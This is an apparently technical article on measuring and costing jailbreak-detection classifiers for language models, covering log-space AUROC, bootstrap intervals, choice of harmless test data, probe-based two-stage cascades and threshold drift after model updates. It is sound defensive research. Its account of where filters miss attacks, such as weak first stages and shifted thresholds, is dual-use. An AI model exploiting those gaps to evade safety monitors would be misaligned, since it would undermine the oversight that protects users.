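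The advantage is much larger for a classifier like C, whose TPR jumps from 0 to 100% at an FPR of 1%. On a test with 1,000 negatives, its TPR at a measured FPR of 1% would be either 0 or 100%, depending on whether more than ten negatives happened to score higher than the attacks. Its log-space AUROC would vary by only about 7 points. The SAA attacks showed that jailbreak detectors can have such jumps, so the claim is sound for them. For a smooth curve, a developer gains more stability by collecting more negatives than by changing the metric.

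Log-space AUROC also has an advantage over the TPR at one FPR because it summarises the classifier's ranking and doesn't depend on finding the right threshold. People often read the TPR at a chosen FPR off the test set's own ROC curve, which assumes that they already knew the threshold that would give exactly that FPR. Nguyen and colleagues found that this can misstate the TPR by more than 30%. They recommend choosing the threshold on separate validation data, then reporting both the TPR and the FPR that it gives on the test set. They don't object to summarising a whole ROC curve on the test set.

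### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for log-space AUROC without any assumption about the shape of the curve. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and repeatedly draws new test sets from it:

1. Draw as many harmful examples as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the harmless examples.
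3. Calculate log-space AUROC on the new sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing the two groups separately keeps their sizes fixed. *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's evaluation of its own filter, also draws separately from each source of data, so a small source can't be left out of a resample. It uses 10,000 resamples and notes that using more makes the ends of the interval more repeatable but doesn't narrow it. Narrowing the interval requires more test data.

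The best way to compare two classifiers is to score both on the same resamples and compute an interval for the difference. An unusual harmless example that hurts both classifiers then largely cancels out, so this interval can be much narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.

The procedure assumes that the examples are independent, which is often untrue of jailbreak tests. Cunningham and colleagues made about 4,000 of their harmful test prompts by rewriting a fixed set of dangerous questions with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates. If a classifier misses one version of a question, it probably misses others too. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, handles the same problem by resampling its 1,136 patients and keeping each patient's images together. A jailbreak test could resample the underlying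 questions in the same way. The interval would usually be wider and would better reflect the uncertainty in the estimate.

Bootstrap resamples also can't contain a harmless example that scores higher than any in the test set. If every attack outscores every harmless example, each resample gives a log-space AUROC of 1.00 and the interval has zero width. The $3/n$ rule still applies, and with 300 harmless examples the true FPR could still be as high as 1%.

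### Variation between training runs

The bootstrap holds the classifier fixed. Retraining the same design with a different data order or random starting point produces somewhat different scores. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* states that its bootstrap intervals leave out any refitting. Someone deciding whether to deploy one particular trained filter can ignore this variation, but a researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs to account for it.

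These differences seem to be largest at low FPRs. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of several versions of the same malware detector, which in most cases differed only in their random seeds. Averaging raised AUROC by a median of only 0.4% over a single version, but it raised the area under the ROC curve below an FPR of 0.1% by a median of 11%.

For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on three orderings of the data. When they retrained the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of a model instead of one, they concluded that any improvement was within the noise between runs. For part of their work, He and colleagues report standard deviations, presumably also over training runs. On Llama-3.1, their penalty for uneven scores raised the average log-space AUROC in the chemical domain from 80.96 to 81.68, with standard deviations of 2.83 and 2.56. That gain could easily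 be chance, although similar gains on Qwen3 and Gemma-2 make it more believable.

Repeating the training doesn't reduce the error from the test set, because every run is scored on the same negatives. Three runs that agree closely may share the same bias from one odd harmless conversation. If the test-set and training errors are independent, their variances add, so standard deviations of 1.7 points from the negatives and 2.6 points from training combine to about 3.1 points.

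### Where the logarithmic axis should start

The logarithmic axis needs a lower limit, and the right limit depends on the number of negatives. *Enrichment Score* (Knight, Naprienko and Irwin, 2022) analyses this problem for LogAUC, the drug-discovery version of the metric, which normally covers FPRs from 0.001 to 1.

Let $y_1$ be the TPR before the first false positive, $y_2$ the TPR between the first and second, and so on. With $n$ decoys and a lower limit $a$ below $1/n$, the area under the curve is

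$$y_1\ln\frac{1}{na}+\sum_{i=2}^{n}y_i\ln\frac{i}{i-1}$$

The lower limit $a$ affects only the weight on $y_1$, the TPR before the first false positive. As $a$ approaches zero, this weight grows without bound and the normalised score approaches $y_1$. With 50 decoys and the usual limit of 0.001, $y_1$ already has 43% of the total weight.

A limit that is too high causes the opposite problem. With 10,000 decoys and a limit of 0.001, the first ten steps of the curve fall outside the range. The TPR is lowest there, so excluding them raises the score.

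Knight and colleagues propose a lower limit of $a=1/(en)$, where $e\approx 2.718$. (One line of the paper has $1/e^n$, but its worked values use $1/(en)$.) The weight on $y_1$ is then always 1, followed by 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29. They describe these weights as falling exponentially, but the fall is slower than that, roughly in proportion to $1/i$. They then adjust LogAUC so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, and call the result the enrichment score:

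$$\text{enrichment score}=\frac{\text{LogAUC}-\text{LogAUC}_{\text{random}}}{1-\text{LogAUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

They tested the idea on the protein TRYB1, with 38 known binders and 100 decoys. They removed every second decoy from the ranked list, which left 50 decoys and kept the curve nearly the same shape. The enrichment scores of the full and reduced lists differed by 0.036 with a fixed lower limit of 0.001, but by only 0.004 with a limit of $1/(en)$.

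This result comes from a single protein, and the number of decoys changed only by a factor of two. Knight and colleagues go further and claim that the enrichment score allows reliable comparisons between test sets of different sizes. Classifier B is a counterexample. Its ROC curve stays the same, but it would score about 0.74 with 50 negatives and about 0.59 with 10,000, because the larger test set extends the range down to FPRs where B does badly. Mysinger and Shoichet used a fixed range for LogAUC to prevent this.

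For jailbreak filters, it seems better to fix the FPR range and use Knight and colleagues' rule to check whether the test set is large enough. By that rule, a minimum FPR of 0.1% suits a test set with about 370 negatives. With far fewer, the first step of the ROC curve gets too much weight. A test set with 10,000 or more negatives could support a minimum below 0.1%, which would bring the FPRs of production filters into the range.

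### Fifty negatives

He and colleagues' tests in the chemical domain show what happens when this check fails. They compared 895 harmful examples from red-teaming with seven separate sets of harmless ones, always over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%. The smallest set, SmolInstruct, has just 50 requests to generate molecules. Its first false positive corresponds to an FPR of 2%, and the distance from 0.1% to 2% is

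$$\frac{\ln(0.02/0.001)}{\ln(0.1/0.001)}\approx 65\%$$

of the logarithmic axis. About 65% of the weight in the score therefore falls on the TPR at zero false positives, which depends on a single harmless request, the one with the highest score. If that request outscored every attack, the log-space AUROC could not exceed 35%, however well the probe ranked the other 49. For Ether0, a set of 325 chemistry problems, the share is about 24%.

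These figures assume a step-shaped curve, with a constant TPR between one false positive and the next. Joining the measured points with sloping lines would spread the weight differently, but it would add no information about FPRs below 2%.

The table gives the share for each set and the log-space AUROC of four probes on Llama-3.1, in percent. The softmax probe gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, and the attention probe learns separately which tokens to weight.

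| Harmless examples | Number | Weight on TPR at zero false positives | Softmax | Attention | SWiM | SC-TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 626 | 10% | 78.29 | 98.81 | 99.84 | 99.87 |
| ChemPile (chemistry texts) | 685 | 8% | 61.52 | 88.13 | 95.44 | 94.45 |
| WildChat, other subjects | 974 | 1% | 83.81 | 57.42 | 83.72 | 87.63 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 546 | 13% | 65.08 | 68.28 | 75.73 | 81.19 |
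| Ether0 | 325 | 24% | 60.56 | 82.65 | 77.85 | 78.30 |
| WildChat, chemistry | 895 | 2% | 65.84 | 52.32 | 63.88 | 68.00 |
| SmolInstruct | 50 | 65% | 53.99 | 78.38 | 56.09 | 62.33 |

In He and colleagues' comparison of training objectives, the overall chemical-domain scores match the unweighted averages of these columns, so SmolInstruct counts as much as a set almost twenty times its size. SC-TopK leads SWiM by about 2.7 points on average. Roughly a third of this lead comes from SmolInstruct, where SC-TopK scores 6.24 points higher on 50 examples. Without that set, SC-TopK would still lead by about 2.2 points.

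### The choice of harmless examples

Sample size can't explain most of the differences in the table. SC-TopK scores 99.87% against MMLU questions and 68.00% against harmless chemistry chats, with the same probe and attacks and hundreds of examples in both sets. Textbook questions presumably look very little like a jailbreak, while real users' chats about reactions and compounds share much more with the attacks, and a probe has to tell the two apart by intent.

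The choice of negatives can also change which classifier scores higher. The attention probe beats the softmax probe by almost 27 points on ChemPile, but loses by more than 13 on WildChat's chemistry chats and by 26 on the other WildChat conversations. A paper that used only textbook material would recommend a probe that does badly on the kind of text a chat service receives.

In the biology domain, RMAttn's score of 56.50% on Llama-3.1 is also an average of two very different results. It scored 93.41% on RT&WC, where the negatives are ordinary WildChat conversations, but 19.58% on Bio-Conv, where the negatives are conversations about biology. SC-TopK scored 96.00% and 68.29% on the same two sets. The harmful examples also differ between the sets, so the negatives may not explain the whole gap.

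Many developers deliberately choose difficult negatives, because easy ones rarely cause false positives and reveal little about where a filter goes wrong. The cost is that the FPR on such a set overstates the FPR in production. At any given threshold, the overall FPR is an average over kinds of traffic:

$$\text{FPR}=\sum_j s_j\,\text{FPR}_j$$

where $s_j$ is the share of harmless traffic that belongs to kind $j$. Suppose a filter flags 2% of borderline prompts and 0.02% of everything else. If borderline prompts make up half of the test set, the measured FPR is 1.01%. If they make up 1% of real traffic, the production FPR is about 0.04%, 25 times lower. The OR-Bench prompts in Cunningham and colleagues' test set should have the same effect.

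To correct for the mix, Berlin and Saxe suggest dividing harmless files into categories, measuring the FPR in each, and letting antivirus vendors choose how to weight the categories, since the large vendors know fairly well which files to expect. A chat service could do the same with subjects and types of request. The weights have to be applied to the FPRs before the score is calculated, because an average of log-space AUROCs is generally not the log-space AUROC of the combined traffic. The correction also needs a reliable estimate of the FPR on ordinary conversations. In the example, half of the production false positives come from ordinary traffic, where only one prompt in 5,000 sets off the filter.

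A developer with a large pool of unlabelled traffic can sample it more efficiently than at random. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes a model that wrongly flags one in a million of ten billion negatives. A random sample of a million would contain no false positives about 37% of the time, even though the full set has 10,000. The paper's method samples likely false positives more often and weights each one correspondingly less, which keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces its variance. A developer could sample conversations that resemble known false alarms in the same way.

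### Harmful examples labelled as harmless

At low FPRs, a tiny share of wrong labels can add more to the measured FPR than the classifier's real mistakes do. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 conversations labeled harmless are actually harmful, an error rate of 0.1%. A filter with a true TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 0.05% would flag about 8 of those 10, plus about 5 conversations that really are harmless. Its measured FPR would be 0.13%, but most of the flags counted as false positives would be correct. Improving the TPR to 100% would make the filter look worse by raising its measured FPR to 0.15%.

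A perfect classifier would give the ten mislabelled conversations the same high scores as the known attacks, so even it would miss about half of the attacks at a threshold strict enough for a measured FPR of 0.05%. Its log-space AUROC from 0.1% to 10% would not change, because the wrong labels affect only FPRs below that range. But if 1% of the negatives were mislabelled, a perfect classifier would score only about 0.70. It would score the same with 0.1% mislabelled if the range ran from 0.01% to 1%, so a lower range requires cleaner labels as well as more data.

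Medical researchers have a similar problem with blood samples. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* (2022) warns that parasites the annotators missed can inflate the FPR on samples from infected patients, and recommends measuring the FPR only on samples from uninfected people. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak filter is text that is almost certain to be harmless, such as exam questions, but the MMLU scores show how easy such text can be to classify.

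He and colleagues screened their chemistry chats instead. They selected candidates by keyword, had Claude Sonnet confirm that each was harmless, and then inspected the remaining chats by hand. This screening removes mislabelled attacks, but it may also remove harmless conversations that look suspicious to a language model. A filter is most likely to flag those by mistake, so the measured FPR could be too low.

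An easier check is to read the harmless examples with the highest scores. At an FPR of 0.1% on 10,000 negatives, only ten of them score above the threshold. Anyone comparing several classifiers should read the highest-scoring harmless examples from each, correct any wrong labels, and evaluate every classifier on the corrected labels. Correcting only the examples one classifier ranks highest would unfairly favour that classifier.

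## Comparing classifiers of different cost

A large language model that reads every conversation can make a good filter, but Kramár and colleagues point out that running one as capable as the model it protects could double the cost of the service. Log-space AUROC does not account for this cost, so a developer paying for the filter also needs to know how much the extra computing improves detection.

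Cunningham and colleagues wanted to replace a large separate classifier with one that reuses computations the policy model already performs, so in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* they plotted each design's log-space AUROC against its compute.

### Separate models, probes and a retrained layer

All their classifiers take only the user's prompt as input. A prompt classifier processes the same text as the policy model, so the two can share computation. Prompts also contain the vast majority of the tokens a model processes.

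The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless and half attempts to extract information about building biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts from a constitution, a document defining permitted and forbidden content. The team disguised some of them, for example with ciphers. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were the rewritten dangerous questions described earlier, and 2,500 came from human attackers and had drawn a model answer that an output classifier judged harmful.

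The separate classifiers came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. XL was the same size as the policy model, and L, M, S and XS were progressively smaller.

Another design adds a copy of the policy model's last layer and retrains only that copy. The earlier layers run once, and their output is used for both the answer and the classification. A suffix added to each prompt asks whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and the retrained layer completes the reply with "harmful" or "not".

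The team also trained three linear probes. The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long text can have little effect on the result. The exponential moving average (EMA) probe scores every token and keeps a running average that gives equal weight to the newest score and the previous average. Its output is the highest value this average reaches. One token with a score of 1 among zeros gives 0.5, and two in a row give 0.75. The suffix probe uses the activations at the end of the added question.

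The table lists the designs from best to worst, with compute as a percentage of the policy model's.

| Classifier | Compute | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XL, fully retrained | 100% | Highest |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | Close to XL, about level with L |
| L | 25% | About level with one retrained layer |
| M | 9% | Between L and the two better probes |
| EMA probe | 0.1%* | Between S and M |
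| Suffix probe | 3% | Between S and M |
| S | 2% | Below the two better probes |
| XS | 0.6% | Below S |
| Mean probe | 0.1%* | Below XS |

Cunningham and colleagues call the figures with asterisks illustrative, because the true values depend on confidential model details. The other figures are approximate.

Loss on held-out training data was a poor guide for choosing between these designs, because the partly retrained models had much higher losses than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues think that starting from a larger model helps a classifier generalise to prompts unlike its training data.

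### Reading a cost-performance plot

The first step is to drop any classifier that another matches or outperforms with less compute. The EMA probe outperforms S with a twentieth of the compute and XS with a sixth, and it does about as well as the suffix probe with a thirtieth. The retrained layer outperforms M with less than half the compute and matches L with about a sixth. This leaves the EMA probe, the retrained layer and XL, and the choice between them depends on the compute budget.

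A classifier can be a poor choice even if no single alternative beats it on both cost and score. As Kramár and colleagues explain, an operator can split traffic at random between two classifiers to reach any point on the straight line between them. Suppose one classifier costs 2% and scores 0.60, and another costs 10% and scores 0.80. Splitting requests evenly between them at random costs 6% and scores 0.70, which is better than using a third classifier that costs 6% and scores 0.65.

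Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, apply similar reasoning to ROC curves. They draw the convex hull, the tightest boundary around all the curves that never bends inward. They then discard every classifier whose curve doesn't touch the hull, because no base rate and no weighting of the two kinds of error could make it the best choice.

A mixture can also have a higher TPR than both of its members at a given FPR. Classifier A from the earlier examples catches 80% of attacks with no false positives, and classifier C catches all attacks once its FPR passes 1%. Sending half the traffic to each gives a TPR of 90% at an FPR of about 0.5%. At that FPR, A alone would catch 80% of attacks and C alone would catch none.

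The next step is to check whether the ranking holds under different compute assumptions. The EMA probe could use five times the illustrative figure and still need less compute than any separate model in the test. The retrained layer's position is less secure because the policy model also has to process its suffix, which is about 90 words, or perhaps 120 tokens. If the suffix adds 3% to compute, that implies an average prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and the layer itself would account for the remaining 1.25%.

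If the average prompt had only 1,000 tokens, the suffix would add 12% and the retrained layer would add about 13% in all. M, which also reads the suffix, would add about 10%, less than the retrained layer, so it would have to go back on the list. The retrained layer would still add less than half as much as L.

The scores could also change, because Cunningham and colleagues trained each smaller model on an amount of data proportional to its size. They acknowledge that training on much more data could shift the comparison in favour of small models.

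Where costs were uncertain, Kramár and colleagues made the assumption that favoured the losing classifier. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the more expensive stage of a two-stage classifier, and treated Pro's thinking tokens as free. Flash still did better at every cost, so counting those tokens would only widen its lead. The error estimates are harder to trust, because most of the points on their plot have overlapping confidence intervals. A classifier that ranks slightly below another may not be worse.

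The choice of performance measure can also affect which classifiers are eliminated. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They estimate that the probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors. The probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, so a plot with AUROC on the vertical axis would eliminate the language model. At an FPR of 1%, however, Llama-3.1-8B had the higher TPR.

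### What extra compute is worth

A developer can't tell from a gain in log-space AUROC alone whether a classifier is worth its extra compute. A gain of 0.05 could mean that the filter catches ten percentage points more attacks at every FPR below 1%. It could also mean that the filter catches ten points more at every FPR above 1% and no more below it, which wouldn't help a developer who runs the filter at an FPR of 0.1%. To make the decision, the developer has to choose an operating point.

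Let $k$ be the compute cost of classifying one exchange, which adds to the expected cost of errors. If two classifiers have thresholds that give the same FPR, their false alarms cost the same. The more expensive classifier is then worth having if

$$\Delta k < r\cdot\Delta\text{TPR}\cdot c_{\text{miss}}$$

The extra compute per exchange has to cost less than the base rate times the added TPR times the cost of a miss.

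McKenzie and colleagues report that, at an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a paper on screening web requests for attacks, reports costs of about \$26 and \$168 per million requests for two fast models, Jev and Clef. Those requests average 600 to 700 tokens and conversations are often longer, so suppose that the language model costs \$1,000 per million conversations and the probe costs nothing.

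Whether the language model is worth the extra money depends as much on the base rate of high-stakes conversations as on the classifiers. If 100 conversations in a million are high-stakes, the language model catches 12 more of them than the cheaper classifier, and it is worth the money if a miss costs more than about \$83. If only one conversation in a million is high-stakes, a miss has to cost more than about \$8,300.

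Extra compute can also pay for itself by reducing false alarms. If the same \$1,000 lowered the FPR from 0.2% to 0.1% without changing the TPR, it would prevent about 1,000 false alarms, at a cost of about \$1 per alarm prevented.

### Two-stage classifiers

A two-stage classifier avoids having to choose between a cheap filter and an expensive one. The cheap first stage reads everything and sends only suspicious examples to the second. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its cost as

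$$\text{total cost}=\text{first-stage cost}+\text{pass rate}\times\text{second-stage cost}$$

The pass rate is the share of harmless examples that the first stage sends to the second. Harmful examples are too rare to affect total compute much. If a probe uses 0.1% of the policy model's compute and passes 5% of traffic to a full-size classifier, the total is $0.1\%+0.05\times100\%=5.1\%$ of the policy model's compute.

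| Pass rate | Total with EMA probe first | Total with retrained layer first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 5.25% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 9.25% |
| 20% | 20.1% | 24.25% |

The formula assumes that the examples passed on take as much compute to classify as the average example. With a streaming filter, it can underestimate the system's compute, because a long exchange has more chances to cross the first threshold and also takes more compute to read. A test set with many borderline prompts makes the formula overestimate compute, because those prompts inflate the pass rate as they do any FPR.

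The simplest two-stage system flags an exchange only if both stages flag it. Its TPR therefore can't exceed the first stage's TPR, and its FPR can't exceed the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage sends to the second. For example, if the first stage sends on 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless exchanges, the system's FPR is at most 5%, and its TPR is at most 95% even with a perfect second stage.

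These limits flatten the right end of the ROC curve. Lowering the second threshold moves the operating point to the right until the system flags everything that the first stage passes, at an FPR of 5%. Lowering it further has no effect, so the curve stays at a TPR of 95% up to an FPR of 10%. This flat part covers 15% of the logarithmic axis, and with a pass rate of 1% it would cover half. The log-space AUROC can't exceed the first stage's TPR, because the curve never rises above it.

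A classifier's own log-space AUROC is therefore a poor guide to its value as a first stage. What matters is its TPR at an FPR equal to the pass rate. With a pass rate of 5%, the three classifiers from the earlier examples would set these ceilings:

| First stage | Its own log-space AUROC | Highest possible TPR of the system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 81% |
| B | 0.64 | 74% |
| C | 0.50 | 100% |

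C has the lowest score but would be the ideal first stage at this pass rate, because it passes every attack on to the second stage.

*Escalate or Close* shows how many attacks a system can miss because of a weak first stage. The task was to catch path traversal attacks, which are web requests that try to read files outside the folders a site makes public. The first stage had not been trained on this kind of attack. It passed the top 20% of traffic to Jev, and the threshold was set so that the whole system flagged about 5% of harmless requests. The system caught 19% of the attacks when the first stage was a simple model based on short sequences of text, and 79% when it was ModernBERT, a small language model. Jev alone caught 99%.

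Passing on only a fifth of the traffic saves about \$20 per million requests, before subtracting the cost of the first stage. If a million requests contain 100 such attacks, the system with ModernBERT misses 20 more than Jev alone would, so it saves about \$1 per extra miss. That would be worthwhile only if the site considered a successful attack almost harmless. At one attack per million requests, the saving would be about \$100 per extra miss.

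If the system flagged an exchange whenever either stage did, the limit on TPR would disappear, but so would most of the savings, because the second stage would have to read everything the first had not flagged. With a first stage that flags 5% of traffic, the second would read 95% instead of 5%. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes an earlier implementation that combined the cost of reading only the exchanges flagged by the first stage with the detection rate of flagging whenever either stage did. No real system could achieve both, so a reader of any cost-performance plot should check that the two numbers come from the same rule.

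### Ten times cheaper, and sometimes better

Cunningham and colleagues used XL as the second stage and tried each of the classifiers that need less compute as the first. With the EMA probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the system used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run XL on everything, without a significant loss in log-space AUROC. The probes and the retrained layer made better first stages than the small separate models.

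The retrained layer generally did better than the EMA probe, but below 5% of XL's cost, the EMA probe was the best first stage. According to the cost formula, this is because the retrained layer alone uses 4.25% of XL's cost. A 5% budget then leaves enough to pass only 0.75% of traffic to XL, compared with 4.9% for the probe.

Some pairs scored slightly higher than XL alone, even though XL was the second stage and the team didn't average the two scores. The team attributes this to the two classifiers making different mistakes, so the first stage removes many more false positives than true positives.

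Suppose the second stage alone catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1% and 90% at 1%. The first stage sends on 99% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts, and its mistakes are independent of the second stage's. The second stage can then use the threshold that gave an FPR of 1%, because the first stage removes nine in ten of those false positives. Together they catch about 89% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 80% for the second stage alone.

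The gain depends on that independence. If the first stage sent the second every harmless prompt that the second would flag, the pair's FPR would remain at 1%. Real classifiers probably fall between full independence and full overlap, since both are likely to flag a borderline question about pathogens. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the improvement on a fixed test set may not hold against attackers who look for prompts the first stage doesn't flag.

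Kramár and colleagues used a better rule for combining the stages, which gives the first stage two thresholds. Their probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless, flags those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only those in between to Gemini. To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to Gemini, then assign prompts from both ends of the probe's ranking to the probe alone, always taking next the ones that add the least error per Gemini call avoided.

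With Flash as the second stage, this system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The two-stage formula implies that it referred about 2% of the text to Flash. Referring 8% of prompts also gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers drew these curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes the best point look somewhat better than it should, though they argue that varying a single parameter distorts the results little.

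McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a more compute-intensive classifier, then averaged the two classifiers' scores. At equal compute, this worked better than either method alone. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. On traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one, so the same rule would run the second classifier mostly on conversations whose label is not in doubt.

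### The cost of Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the compute of four successive systems. The first used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. The second replaced them with a single exchange classifier, which processes the answer together with the prompt. This made some disguised answers easier to recognise, but it used 50% more compute because a larger model processed the answers.

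| System | Classifiers | Share passed to second stage | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Haiku 3.5 for prompts, a smaller model for answers | No second stage | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Haiku 3.5 for both together | No second stage | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small internal model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 10% | 27.8 |
| Production system | A linear probe, then the probe and Claude Haiku 4.5 together | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

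The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction in compute for the production system relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The exact ratio in the table is 43. Relative to the last-generation system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

The two-stage formula explains much of this. In the cascade, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second, so the total is $0.33+0.10=0.43$ of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The paper reports that the first stage makes up 77% of that total, so making the second stage cheaper saves little once a small model screens all the traffic.

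Replacing the small model with a probe removes nearly all of that 77%. The production system then uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, roughly an eighth of what the cascade uses, which again matches the paper. Passing on only 5.5% of traffic reduces compute by a factor of 18. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from the newer classifier model and a more efficient way of running it. The paper's figure for these changes is a factor of 3. Someone who adds a probe to an existing classifier shouldn't expect a 40-fold reduction.

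In its post on the system, Anthropic claims an overhead of about 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. This is consistent with the table, since the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%. The same classifier would add a larger percentage in the shadow deployment, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, because that model is cheaper than Opus 4.0.

For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines the logits of the two classifiers. A logit is the logarithm of the odds that an exchange is harmful:

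$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's logit is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −3 (about 5%), the final logit, which combines the two, is −0.25 (44%). An exchange that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the second stage, so the limit on TPR remains.

In tests on stored jailbreaks, an equally weighted average of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier let fewer attacks through than either alone. It also did better than a more expensive combination of two separate classifiers. The probe's ranking of jailbreak attempts agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings did with each other, which supports the idea that probes and separate models make different mistakes. This doesn't show that they disagree about harmless exchanges, which they would need to do for the pair to reduce false positives.

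On the same stored data, a two-stage version outperformed the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of its compute. This implies that the first stage passed about 1% of inputs to the second, well below the 5.5% passed in production.

### Shared computation and latency

The probe adds little compute because it reuses activations that the policy model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier based on the smaller Gemma 3 4B would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. By this estimate, the illustrative 0.1% for the EMA probe looks too high.

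The saving applies only if the text has already gone through the policy model and the operator has kept the activations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that scoring any other text takes an extra run of the model. A company that used probes to check old conversations would have to run the model again unless it had stored the activations.

Extracting the activations also takes time, but apparently very little. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured the time to capture one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. The delay was too small to detect with one input at a time and 0.067% with eight at once. The captured data took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on text length. These figures don't include running the probe, and a probe that uses every layer would require capturing more data.

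A classifier that uses more compute doesn't always add more latency. A separate model can use a lot of compute without making the user wait if it runs on other hardware and reads the prompt at the same time as the policy model. The suffix probe and the retrained layer use less compute than L but may delay the first word of the answer, because the policy model also has to process the suffix. A two-stage system delays only the exchanges that it passes to the second stage.

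Probes have a speed advantage when the filter reads the answer, because they can score each token as the policy model produces it. A separate classifier has to process the token afterwards, so it is always at least one step behind. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) measured less than 1 millisecond for its probes, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for typical generation. The paper counts the full running time of a separate guard model as added waiting time for the user. This is correct if the guard waits for the complete answer, but it overstates the delay for a classifier that reads the prompt in parallel or checks the answer in batches as it appears, as the exchange classifier does.

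Sharing computation also ties the filter to one model, because a probe learns from that model's activations. A new policy model needs a new probe, while a separate text classifier can stay in place. Training a probe usually takes little compute, but Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts took 22 times as much. They avoided most of this increase with probe designs that trained only on short prompts and had nearly the same error (2.53%, against 2.38% with long prompts included). A developer who uses someone else's model through an interface that returns only text can't use a probe and has to choose among the separate classifiers on the plot.

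## What a test-set score does not show about a deployed filter

A probe's scores can change when the developer updates the model it reads. Log-space AUROC may stay the same despite the change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score shifts by the same amount, the same number of harmless examples outscore each harmful one, so both log-space and ordinary AUROC are unchanged.

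A filter with a fixed threshold, however, now flags a different share of traffic. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and an update moves every score by the same amount, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the harmless scores. The FPR changes as follows:

| FPR before the update | Scores fall by 0.5 SD | Scores rise by 0.5 SD | Scores rise by 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
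| 0.1% | 0.017% | 0.48% | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | 0.008% | 0.26% | 1.1% |

A shift in the scores changes the false positive rate (FPR) by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A rise of half a standard deviation in the scores multiplies an FPR of 1% by 3.4 and an FPR of 0.05% by more than 5. A fall in the scores is harder to notice, because users complain less while the filter misses more attacks.

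### Old thresholds on updated models

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measures how far real updates move the operating point. Shire and Kim trained linear probes on open models with up to 9 billion parameters, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the same probe and threshold on an updated version of the model. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two data sets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

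The FPR at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. These five show the range:

| Update | FPR after, as a multiple of FPR before | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B chat model to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
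| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The multiples are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so a million harmless exchanges would produce about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. It fell by about 0.005 both in the first row, where the filter had become far too strict, and in the last, where it had become far too lax.

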